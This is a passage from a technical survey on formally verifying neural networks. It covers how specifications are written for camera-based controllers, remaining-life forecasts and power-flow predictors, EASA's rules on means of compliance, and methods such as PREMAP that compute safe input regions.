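The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this makes the verifier's task harder. Suppose x lies between −0.2 and 1, and the property requires f(x) to stay between x and x + 0.4. The extended network computes f(x) − x, which is 0 for positive x and −2x for negative x, so it stays between 0 and 0.4 and the property holds. Interval arithmetic, however, bounds f(x) between 0 and 1.2 and −x between −1 and 0.2, so it bounds their sum between −1 and 1.4, which is too wide to prove the property. This is the dependency problem again, because the skip connection adds another path from x to the output.

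On the real queries, neither verifier gave an answer for about 80% of the cells, even though ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues allowed α,β-CROWN up to 12 hours. They suspect that mixing input and output caused this. In the cells that the verifiers did decide, most bands were correct, but in a few the network's output was about 5% beyond the limit. Widening every band by 10% lowered the closed-loop result only from 84% to 83%. That result still depends on the bands, which were unproved for most of the cells.

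They turned the queries into the benchmark LinearizeNN, which appeared in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and was still in use in 2026. Ladner and colleagues attribute the skip connection to the limits of VNN-LIB. Version 2.0 can express arithmetic on inputs and outputs together, so users no longer have to rebuild the network to state such a requirement, although the verifier still has to handle both paths from x.

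### Images the generator never draws

The main objection to all of these proofs is that they cover only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every image the camera could record. Sydney Katz and colleagues state their guarantee with this limitation.

A proof still holds if the generator produces images that no camera would record, because these only enlarge the region, like the impossible switch values between 0 and 1. But the proof doesn't cover images that a camera would record and the generator fails to produce. Sydney Katz and colleagues therefore measured the generator's recall, which is how well its images cover the plausible ones. High recall is evidence that the proof covers most of what the camera records. However, the property must hold for every image, and recall can be measured only against images someone has collected. If the collection has no images of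 a wet runway, the generator's failure to produce them doesn't lower its score.

A narrower range for the latent variables also means fewer images per state. Sydney Katz and colleagues limited both of their latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. Cai and colleagues used a much narrower range in their second example, a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Their generator has four latent variables, drawn in training from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each. The chance that a random draw falls within all four limits is about four in a billion, so the proof covers little more than one appearance of the road and the vehicle.

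Another VNN-COMP benchmark tests such a generator directly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and the verifier tries to prove that a second network, reading the image, estimates nearly the same distance. This test can detect when the generator draws the wrong scene, but it can't detect real scenes that the generator never draws.

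*SAVER* (2024) uses a sampling experiment to show how much the choice of images can matter. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centre line with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise corrupts every pixel of TaxiNet's reduced image. After 100 metres, the aircraft must be within 1 metre of the line at least 90% of the time. The steering rule would easily achieve this with perfect estimates of p and θ, but 381 simulated runs were enough to show that TaxiNet doesn't achieve it with the noise. This result doesn't contradict the guarantees from the generator, which was not designed to produce such noise.

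### Larger images and a margin for realism

Later work has tackled the size and realism of the images. In the braking example, Cai and colleagues replaced the simple networks with convolutional ones, and then with transformers that draw and read colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, which contain 24 times as many numbers as the taxiing images. The convolutional version was again easier to verify when it issued commands less often. They proved 27% of the states safe at 20 commands per second and 60% at 5 per second, although simulations showed slightly more crashes at the slower rate. The transformer version took about 3,600 machine-hours.

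Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a different kind of generator, an autoencoder, for a simulated car. One network, the encoder, compresses an image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers, called latent variables, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. To define a region, they encoded the images for one range of steering commands, such as 0.1 to 0.4, and enclosed samples from that part of the latent space in a many-sided shape. The verifier then had to prove that every image decoded from the shape leads to a command in the same range.

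Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, against five such requirements. Both met all five on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. They then retrained the autoencoder on images with altered brightness or motion blur. NvidiaNet failed the requirement for commands from 0.1 to 0.4 when brightness varied by 20%. ResNet18 passed at 20% and 40% but failed two requirements at 50%.

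Nobody can tell from the eight variables that define these regions how far the car is from the edge of the lane, so the results don't lead to a closed-loop guarantee as they do for the aircraft. There is also a problem with how images are assigned to a range. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but their formula selects images by the controller's own command. Under the formula, an image on which the controller wrongly steers left would help define the region for steering left. The property would then have the same weakness as robustness, because the requirement would come from the network's own output.

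Their proofs also assume that replacing a real image with its decoded version hardly changes the controller's command, with a target of about 1%. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar margin into the proof by assuming that, for every state, each real image lies within some distance ε of an image the generator can produce for that state. The verifier must then cover every image within ε of a generated one, so the guarantee applies to the real camera if the assumption holds.

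The extra margin makes verification harder, so Ma and colleagues give up on covering every starting state. They draw N starting states at random and prove, for each one, that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps whatever the latent variables are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all starting states that are safe is then at least

(share of the N states proved safe) − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

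For example, if the verifier proves all 1,000 sampled states safe, then at least 94.8% of starting states are safe, with 99% confidence. This requires the sampled states to come from the same distribution as the starting states in later use.

Ma and colleagues applied the method to simulated aircraft, cars and drones, and to a physical F1/10 car in a miniature city, for which they labelled 400 photographs by hand. ε replaces a vague worry about realism with a number that someone can test on new photographs, although no finite set of photographs can prove it. A larger ε also means that fewer controllers will pass verification.

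### A classifier in place of the precondition

Cheng and colleagues had earlier taken a different approach that needs no generator. They studied a network developed by Audi that reads camera images and returns the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

Their precondition is a second network, a small classifier trained to recognise a right bend. Its inputs are the values of the neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers, which represent the image as a short list of numbers. The verifier searches for values that the classifier labels "right bend" but that make the remaining layers steer far left. It can ignore all the earlier layers, which make up most of the network, so the size of the image doesn't matter.

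If the neurons could take any value, the proof would have to cover combinations that no real image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images, and sometimes the differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only within these ranges, so the car needs a run-time check that warns when a value falls outside them.

They used this method to prove the requirement about steering far left. They couldn't prove that the network never outputs a suggestion to drive straight on in a right bend, and they suspected that the cause was the network itself.

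The assurance also depends on the classifier. If it recognises every right bend, the proof covers every right bend that stays within the recorded ranges. If it misses some, Cheng and colleagues claim the guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. This claim requires the network to behave safely on any training images the classifier missed.

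This number can look better than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those showing right bends. If 1% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 0.5%. The guarantee then holds with a probability of 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half of the right bends. The missed bends are also unlikely to be random. The classifier and the steering output use the same neurons as input, so if the earlier layers make a bend look like a straight road, the classifier will probably miss it and the car may well drive straight on.

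Some preconditions can't be learned this way. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect traffic in the neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network discards information it doesn't need for its output, so the last layers may no longer contain any information about the other cars. A generator doesn't have this problem, since its inputs can include any quantity recorded with the training images.

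## Predicting wear and power flow: requirements on forecasts

People can measure a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line, so they can agree on what the network should have answered. But when a network predicts that a bearing will last another 200 hours, nobody can know the correct answer until the bearing fails. If maintenance goes well, someone replaces the bearing before then, and its true remaining life is never observed.

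Some predictions have a right answer that a specification can use. A learned index, for example, is a network that predicts where a record sits in a sorted database. The true position can be looked up, so in the VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, Q limits the error in the predicted position. The true life of a half-worn bearing isn't known yet, so Q has to be a condition that any sensible prediction would satisfy, whatever the true life turns out to be.

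### Stability, monotonicity and if-then ranges

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, wrote such requirements for three networks that estimate remaining useful life, the time a part has left before it fails. *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) presents them as a test problem for verifiers. Each network takes a recent history of sensor measurements, 400 to 800 numbers, and outputs an estimate of the remaining life. With a good estimate, an airline could replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

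The benchmark has three kinds of property. The percentages in these examples come from the benchmark, while the hours and vibration levels only serve as an illustration:

| Property | Region (P) | Requirement (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| stability | two readings in a recorded history change by up to 20% | the predicted life changes by at most 10 hours |
| monotonicity | the wear readings in a recorded history rise by up to 20% | the predicted life doesn't rise |
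| if-then | every vibration reading lies between 2 and 3 | the predicted life is 300 to 500 hours |

Stability here means local robustness, which is unrelated to the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor. It requires that a small sensor fault not move the date of a repair by weeks. The benchmark changes 2 to 16 readings by 5% to 40%. At the upper end the requirement becomes debatable, because a 40% rise in 16 vibration readings could also be real damage, and then the prediction should fall sharply. An engineer has to choose changes that could plausibly be noise but are too small or too brief to be wear.

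The network's predictions should be monotonic because bearing wear is irreversible. If two bearings have the same history except that one shows more wear, the network shouldn't predict a longer remaining life for the more worn one.

Both requirements only compare the network's predictions with each other, so a network can satisfy them even if all its predictions share an error. A network that always predicts 400 hours satisfies both. So does a good network with 500 hours added to every prediction, but airlines that trusted it would leave bearings in service long after they should have failed.

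The if-then property can detect it because it specifies a number of hours, but it is also the hardest to write because someone has to know how long bearings in that condition last. If the engineer allows anything from 0 to 10,000 hours, the proof is easy but guarantees almost nothing, while with a range of only 390 to 410 hours the network may fail verification because real bearings vary more than that.

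### Reducing monotonicity to one run

In full, the monotonicity requirement compares two runs of the network, like the requirement that moving an intruder further away never raises the "clear of conflict" score:

for every x and u: (u is the same as x except for higher wear readings) implies f(u) ≤ f(x).

The verifier has to search over both histories, so it faces up to 1,600 numbers instead of 800. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, avoid this by replacing each requirement on all inputs with a set of local ones, each about a single history from the test data. With x fixed, f(x) is just a number that anyone can compute. If it is 100 hours, the requirement becomes

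for every u: (u is the recorded history with wear readings up to 20% higher) implies f(u) ≤ 100.

This is an ordinary property with one run and a fixed limit, but it is weaker than monotonicity. Suppose the network predicts a life of 100 hours for the recorded history, 60 hours with 10% more wear and 90 hours with 20% more. Neither prediction with added wear exceeds 100 hours, so these inputs satisfy the local property. But the predicted life rises by 30 hours when the added wear increases from 10% to 20%, which violates monotonicity.

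Like other robustness properties, the local ones do not cover nearly all possible inputs, since even the widest stability region fixes at least 384 readings at their recorded values. The argument for the method therefore depends on the test data being representative. Kirov and colleagues left for future work the tasks of collecting evidence that the reduction is good enough and calculating how much it can miss.

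Comparing two runs is feasible for some forecasts. Another group of networks in the learned-index benchmark estimates how many database records match a query. A broader query can't match fewer records, so the benchmark requires the estimate to be monotonic across pairs of inputs. The benchmark's 194 instances include both error limits and monotonicity requirements, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them in 2026. However, the inputs have at most 308 numbers, and nobody has reported a comparable result for the bearing networks.

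A designer can also build monotonicity into the model. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) does this for aircraft engines with a tree of simple rules that calculates its outputs as running totals. The paper lists four properties that the model should have under stated conditions, but does not report using a solver to confirm them. It also argues that such proofs are infeasible for an unconstrained network with a million parameters. That is too pessimistic about local properties, since in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 18 of them for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The argument is more convincing for monotonicity over all inputs.

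One of the four properties concerns the end of an engine's life and depends on the damage that the model itself estimates. As the paper points out, this property doesn't cover a failure that the model doesn't register. The if-then ranges for the bearings avoid this weakness because they start from sensor readings, but they would also miss a fault that doesn't show up in those readings.

### What the verifiers found

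Kirov and colleagues computed bounds to try to prove each property and ran simulations to look for counterexamples. Their work was part of a project by Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation in Europe. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the project's 2023 report used the bearing estimator to show how formal methods, together with statistics, can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The report also concluded that the tools needed further development, above all to handle networks with many inputs.

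Verification tools can now handle this example. In VNN-COMP 2026, seven tools solved all 62 instances, with time limits averaging just under six minutes. They proved 45 properties and refuted 17.

The refutations were easy to find. SobolBox, a tool that tests inputs without computing guaranteed bounds, found all 17. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples, so an engineer using only CORA would have been left with 17 "unknown" results.

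It is harder to say what the 17 violations mean for an airline. The totals don't separate the three kinds of property. A script places the stability and monotonicity regions around randomly chosen test points, and the proposers varied the regions' widths, so a violation could come from an erratic network or from a region too wide for the requirement to be fair.

### What EASA lets a proof count for

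A manufacturer that wants approval for equipment has to show that it meets a list of objectives, and regulators call an accepted way of showing this a means of compliance. EASA says the project identified some formal methods as efficient means of compliance with the objectives in EASA's concept paper, its guidance on machine learning. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins researcher Cofer (2023) is a little more cautious and calls them "anticipated" means of compliance. The 2023 report doesn't recommend any particular tool. A proof can therefore serve as evidence for specific objectives, such as stability, but it isn't enough by itself to get a network approved.

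Cofer uses "stability" for the response to small changes around the training data and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the edge of the system's intended operating conditions. The VNN-COMP description calls the first property "robustness". A manufacturer who submitted a proof of that property as evidence of robustness in Cofer's sense would have shown only stability. An if-then property whose region reaches the edge of the permitted conditions would be closer to what is needed.

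Those permitted conditions are also the natural source of P. In the process Cofer outlines, the manufacturer derives them from the equipment requirements, then collects training and test data to cover them. P is then defined before anyone knows what the verifier can handle, which makes it harder to shrink P until the proof succeeds.

A proof matters more when a failure would be more serious. For functions whose failure would have only minor effects, Cofer suggested that a manufacturer could treat the network as a black box, test it against its requirements and document how it was trained. For critical functions, the manufacturer would also have to show that the network has no unintended behaviour, and formal methods are one way to do this. But Cofer thought this realistic only for small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs. The bearing networks have at least 400 inputs, so they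 don't fit that description.

The estimator in the EASA project currently supports maintenance on the ground, and *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* notes that airlines may rely on such health monitoring only for maintenance tasks that don't affect safety. The proofs would matter much more if the same network advised pilots about a failing part in flight, a use that Ladner and colleagues also mention.

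EASA's rules are still changing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable means of compliance, as the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion* (2026) listed a third issue of the concept paper as open for comments. In November 2026, *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* described the rules for assuring this kind of maintenance software as still being written. A manufacturer can therefore offer a proof as evidence today, but can't yet point to a finished rule on how much weight it carries.

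### Power settings that the equations can check

The operator of a power grid regularly has to decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading anything. Engineers call this problem AC optimal power flow. Solving it takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the loads, the amounts of power that customers draw at each point of the grid.

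As with the bearing, the specification doesn't contain the right answer. But physics gives equations that any workable answer must satisfy, so Q can require the prediction to satisfy them. The VNN-COMP benchmark, which researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed, checks four kinds of constraint:

- Power balance: the power arriving at each point equals the power leaving it.
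- Thermal limits: no line carries more power than it can take.
- Generation limits: each generator stays within its range.
- Voltage limits: the voltage at each point stays within its range.

The last two are simple limits on the network's outputs. Power balance is more difficult, as a grid with a single line shows. Suppose a power station supplies a town over a line that delivers 100·sin(angle) megawatts, where the angle measures how far the voltage at one end runs ahead of the voltage at the other. The network takes the town's load as input and sets the angle to 0.6 degrees per megawatt. For a load of 50 MW, the angle is 30 degrees and the line delivers exactly 50 MW. For 60 MW, the angle is 36 degrees and the line delivers 58.78 MW, which is 1.22 MW too little.

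No useful range of loads would pass if Q required perfect balance, because a network that approximates a curve is almost always slightly off. Q therefore allows a tolerance, such as

−1 ≤ load − 100·sin(angle) ≤ 1.

VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express sines, so the proposers added the equations to the network as extra layers. The first part predicts the settings using only ReLUs and weighted sums. The second part takes the loads and predicted settings, applies the sines, cosines and squares, and returns the size of each violation. Q is then just a limit on an output. Joining the plant model to the quadrotor's controller similarly turned a statement about the next state into one about outputs.

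The extra layers bring back the dependency problem, because the load now affects the result both directly and through the predicted angle. For loads from 45 to 55 MW, the true imbalance runs from −0.40 to 0.54 MW, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −9.46 to 9.60 MW. Splitting the load range into 32 equal parts is enough to prove the 1 MW limit in this example, but the benchmark's smallest grid has 22 inputs, too many to split this finely.

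The results of the two benchmarks reflect this difference:

| Tool | Bearings: proved | Bearings: violated | Power flow: proved | Power flow: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 45 | 17 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 17 | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 45 | 17 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 45 | 17 | 16 | 3 |
| n2v | 45 | 17 | 13 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |

A dash means that the tool solved no instances or didn't take part. The power-flow benchmark has 69 instances, with an average time limit of ten minutes, and α,β-CROWN solved all but one. Network size alone can't explain why the other tools did worse on it, since the smallest power-flow networks have 4,000 parameters and the smallest bearing network has 60,000.

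### Who chooses the range

The benchmark's regions are ranges of load around a case for which a workable solution exists. How far they extend makes a great difference, as the town's power line shows:

| Load | Largest imbalance | Limit of 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 49 to 51 MW | 0.10 MW | proved |
| 45 to 55 MW | 0.54 MW | proved |
| 40 to 60 MW | 1.22 MW | violated |
| 30 to 70 MW | 3.09 MW | violated |

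The network is the same in every row. A supplier who reported only the first row could truthfully say that a verifier had proved the network's power balance to within 1 MW. But if the town's load swings between 30 and 70 MW every day, the proof covers only a twentieth of that range.

A range can also be too wide to be fair. The line can never deliver more than 100 MW, so if the region included a load of 105 MW, every possible network would violate the limit. The loads at the centre of each region in the benchmark have a workable solution, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the changes around them don't exactly follow physical laws. Some combinations of loads may therefore be unrealistic or impossible to serve.

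The proposers chose the ranges and tolerances by experiment, adjusting both until a simple search no longer found counterexamples easily. This makes a good test of verifiers because it removes the easy cases. It is the wrong method for a grid operator, because the resulting tolerance describes what the neural network seems to manage rather than what the grid can withstand. An operator would start from the daily swings in load and the imbalance that the grid's reserves can absorb.

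The six violations come from instances that the proposers had already searched for violations without finding any. SuperSimple, which uses the same kind of search, found none of the six, while three of the full verifiers found all of them. An operator who relied on the simple search would have accepted those six limits as safe.

Each of the 62 proofs shows that a violation stays below the tolerance, but not how far below. To find the worst case, an engineer would lower the tolerance until the proof fails, using the same halving search that finds the largest region for a quadrotor. For the town's line and loads from 40 to 60 MW, the search would converge to 1.22 MW. The competition required only a check of whether each limit holds, so its results don't include worst-case figures in megawatts.

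None of the four constraints covers cost, even though the network is meant to predict the cheapest settings. A network could satisfy all four while running the most expensive generators. Cost is harder to check because the cheapest settings differ for every load and no simple equation gives them.

An operator can check each prediction before using it by putting the predicted settings into the power-flow equations, and can switch to a slower conventional solver if the settings don't satisfy them. A proof shows in advance for which loads the operator won't need that solver. An airline can't check a prediction about a bearing this way, because no equation shows today whether a prediction of 200 hours is right.

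## Computing the safe region from a trained network

The network for the town's power line stayed within its 1 MW limit for every load from 45 to 55 MW, but not for every load from 40 to 60 MW. Testing ranges one at a time is slow and shows only whether each range passes. An engineer can instead compute all the loads for which the network meets the limit, which in this example are those from 0 to about 58.5 MW. The engineer still has to supply the requirement, but the computation finds the region.

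### The weakest precondition

Edsger Dijkstra introduced this way of reasoning for ordinary programs in 1975. If x must be above 10 after the instruction "subtract 5 from x", it must be above 15 before it. Requiring x to be above 20 would also work, but it would exclude acceptable starting values such as 18. Dijkstra called the condition that excludes no acceptable starting values the weakest precondition.

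For a network and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy Q. Papers on neural networks usually call this set the preimage. A property with postcondition Q holds exactly when the input region given by its precondition lies inside the preimage.

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with the requirement that the output is at most 0.5. Since f(x) is the absolute value of x, the weakest precondition is −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5.

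This set is a single interval, but others have gaps. The network g adds a narrow spike to f, and its output is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1 except between about 0.5003 and 0.5007. Its weakest precondition on [−1, 1] therefore consists of two separate intervals.

Within a part of the input space where no ReLU switches, the network is a linear formula, so the inputs that meet a linear requirement form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. To find the exact set of inputs that meet the requirement, a program has to collect the polytopes from all these parts, and the number of polytopes can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an exact method on a network with only 20 ReLUs that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots. The method took 53 minutes on average to find the set for one lot, and it couldn't handle their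 larger controllers.

### Inner and outer approximations

Since the exact set is usually out of reach, programs compute a simpler set that lies inside it or one that encloses it.

Every input in an inner approximation satisfies Q, so the inner approximation can serve as a safe region. Inputs outside it may satisfy Q too. An outer approximation contains every input that satisfies Q, but it may also contain inputs that break it, so it can only rule inputs out. For the parking network, one edge of the outer approximation for lot 1 is the line

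−0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 = 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of the vehicle, each from 0 to 2. The network therefore never assigns a vehicle to lot 1 if x₂ is above 1.18. The lot itself ends at x₂ = 1, and the outer approximation doesn't settle what happens between 1 and 1.18.

### Building the region from bounds and cuts

In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) build an inner approximation of the safe region from the same linear bounds that verifiers use. A verifier checks whether the highest value of the bound is within the limit. Their method instead finds the inputs for which the bound stays within the limit.

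Suppose x runs from −1 to 1.4 and the output of f must be at most 0.5:

1. **Bound the output.** Adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives f(x) ≤ x/6 + 7/6. This bound is at most 0.5 only if x ≤ −4, which is outside the range, so the inner approximation is empty.
2. **Cut the range in half, at 0.2.** On the right half, f(x) is exactly x, so the inputs from 0.2 to 0.5 qualify. On the left half, the new bound is f(x) ≤ 1/3 − 2x/3, which is at most 0.5 if x ≥ −0.25. The inner approximation now runs from −0.25 to 0.5 and covers 75% of the true set.
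3. **Choose the piece with the most to gain and cut it.** The right half is finished, so the program cuts the left half at −0.4. The bounds now prove the requirement from −0.5 to −0.4 and on all of the piece from −0.4 to 0.2. The result is the complete set from −0.5 to 0.5.

If the program stops early, its inner approximation is still valid but smaller. To get an outer approximation, it uses lower bounds instead. In the example, ReLU(x) is at least x and ReLU(−x) is at least 0, so f(x) is at least x. This rules out every x above 0.5 without any cuts.

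To choose the next piece, the program draws random inputs from each piece and runs the network on them. It then compares how many satisfy Q with how many the bounds have already proved to satisfy it. The samples only guide the search, and the guarantee for each input in the region comes from the bounds.

With several inputs, the program must also choose which one to cut. The 2023 version chose the cut that added the most volume, but this doesn't help when the inner approximation is still empty, as in step 1. So Zhang and colleagues also measured how close the sampled inputs were to meeting the bounds, which halved the computing time on average. For images, the program splits on ReLUs instead of inputs.

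### How much of the region the programs find

The main measure is coverage, the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true set. For the parking network, PREMAP took about a second to find four polytopes covering 94.5% of the true set on average.

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a faster version, PREMAP2. It chooses better ReLUs to split, draws new samples when a piece has too few, and skips bound computations that the samples suggest would achieve nothing. They compared both versions on inner approximations for five control tasks, splitting on ReLUs, with a limit of ten minutes:

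| Task | PREMAP: coverage | PREMAP: time | PREMAP2: coverage | PREMAP2: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| choosing a parking lot | 91.5% | 0.9 s | 100% | 0.2 s |
| vertical collision avoidance | 90.5% | 3.9 s | 96.4% | 0.8 s |
| landing a spacecraft | 48.8% | 600 s | 75.0% | 30 s |
| balancing a pole on a cart | 26.6% | 600 s | 77.6% | 21 s |
| aircraft joining a formation | 0% | 600 s | 46.5% | 596 s |

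The programs stopped once they reached 90% on the first two tasks or 75% on the others. The last row understates the original PREMAP's performance, because Zhang and colleagues had reached 75% on the formation task in about three minutes by splitting the inputs instead of the ReLUs.

Björklund and colleagues also tested traffic-sign classifiers, letting a small patch of each image take any colours. PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one. The original version did so in 50% and 36% of cases.

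Coverage measures how much of the true set the computed region contains, so a network can have high coverage and still be unsafe on most inputs. In the worked example, the finished region covers 100% of the true set but only 42% of the range from −1 to 1.4. On the other 58%, the network breaks the requirement. Coverage is an estimate, since both volumes come from random samples. Björklund and colleagues added confidence intervals, which for most tasks were less than one percentage point wide with 2,000 samples.

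Even so, a partial region can be more useful than a verdict of "violated". For one property of the pole-balancing controller, α,β-CROWN correctly reported a violation, while PREMAP took less than four seconds to find two polytopes covering about 95% of the inputs for which the property holds.

### Preconditions from neuron patterns

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues record which of the network's ReLUs are on (positive output) and which are off (zero output) for a given input, and treat that pattern as a candidate precondition.

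In the small network, x = 0.3 turns the first ReLU on and the second off. Every positive x gives the same pattern and an output of x. Requiring the output to be at most 0.5 gives the region from 0 to 0.5, which is half of the weakest precondition. In a larger network, the region for a complete pattern may contain little more than the input it came from. The program therefore removes neurons from the pattern as long as Reluplex can still prove the postcondition.

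A method that needs less computation records the patterns that many inputs produce in one layer and trains a decision tree to predict the network's output from them. A verifier must then prove the tree's rules, which may be wrong. On one ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern in the fifth layer that 109,417 of their 384,221 recorded inputs shared, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The pattern failed verification at first, but Reluplex proved a stricter version within five minutes. They also proved 3,600 smaller regions in about a minute each.

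Such a pattern can also shorten other proofs by serving as the middle condition in the rule of sequence. Reluplex took 31 minutes to prove one property directly, but seven minutes to prove it in two parts.

They did not prove all of their results. To speed up a digit classifier, they skipped its later layers whenever a pattern in the earlier layers predicted the answer, using only patterns that were right on at least 98% of validation images. This cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool based on this work and reports a first trial on models that combine images and language.

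### Preconditions with only a measured accuracy

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool that works backwards through a network's layers from a condition on the output to a limit on each input. A layer usually can't be inverted exactly, so DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation. The paper borrows Dijkstra's term, but DeepInfer doesn't compute a set of inputs that guarantees Q. Instead, it compares how often new data break the limits with the average on validation data, and labels each prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

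The backward rules, as printed, keep the direction of an inequality when a weight is negative, so they can give the wrong region even for a single neuron. For a layer that computes y = −x, with the requirement y ≥ 1, they give x ≥ −1, but the correct precondition is x ≤ −1.

DeepInfer has no proof behind it, so the case for it rests on test results. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 networks that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, such as whether a patient has diabetes. For the more accurate networks, they report an average recall of 0.98, meaning it approved 98% of the correct predictions. A tool that approved everything would have a recall of 1, so recall doesn't measure how many wrong predictions DeepInfer stops, which is what matters for safety. One diabetes network made 34 wrong predictions out of 153, and DeepInfer approved 33 of them. Of the predictions it approved,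 78.1% were correct, compared with 77.8% of all the network's predictions.

The classifier that recognised right bends for the Audi network was also a learned precondition, but in that case a verifier proved that the postcondition held whenever the classifier accepted an image.

### Checking inputs in operation

A region made of polytopes is easy to check while the controller is running. Each polytope is defined by linear inequalities, so the software checks whether the current measurements satisfy all the inequalities of at least one polytope. If they do, it uses the network's command. Otherwise it hands control to a fallback, such as an emergency brake, a simpler controller or a person.

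With the inner approximation from −0.25 to 0.5, the software would use the network at x = 0.3 and the fallback at x = 0.7. It would also use the fallback at x = −0.4, even though the network's output of 0.4 is acceptable there. Such false alarms occur because the inner approximation omits some safe inputs.

An even simpler check is to run the network and test whether its output satisfies Q. For a single run, this gives the same answer as the exact weakest precondition, without the false alarms of an inner approximation. The computed region is more useful before deployment, because it shows where and how often the fallback will be needed. The share of the volume can be a poor estimate of that frequency if some inputs are much more common than others, so PREMAP2 lets the engineer give common or dangerous inputs more weight.

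The engineer also has to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which it can take over. In the cruise control example, handing over to the emergency brake is too late once the gap is shorter than the braking distance. The fallback's safety is a closed-loop property, so a region computed from one run of the network can't establish it. The search for a quadrotor's largest Lyapunov region does include the next state, but it adjusts only the region's size, because the function V has already fixed its shape.

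### What the network does and what it should do

A region computed from a trained network describes what the network does, including its mistakes. In an example from Gopinath and colleagues, a digit classifier mistook a handwritten 1 for a 2, and they computed a region around that image in which the network also outputs "2". The region contains many more images that the network gets wrong in the same way. It is a correct precondition for the output "2", but it would be a bad specification because it includes these errors.

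The usual reply is that Q still comes from the designer. This works when Q expresses a real requirement, such as keeping the power balance within 1 MW, because a badly trained network will then have a small or empty region, and the fault will be visible. The reply fails for the digit, where Q was just the answer the network had given. For some of the ACAS Xu regions, Gopinath and colleagues obtained a judgement that could not have come from the network by asking experts on the system, who confirmed that the advice was right.

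Even with a good Q, the designer has to say where the network is supposed to work. Otherwise a team can compute the region, declare it the precondition and report that the network satisfies its specification, which would be true of any network. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by checking whether the network satisfies Q on at least a stated share of a region chosen in advance. For the parking network, the chosen region is the first lot and the share is 90%. If the town's load ranges from 30 to 70 MW, the power-line network meets its limit on only about 71% of that range, so loads above 58.5 MW need either a better network or the conventional solver.
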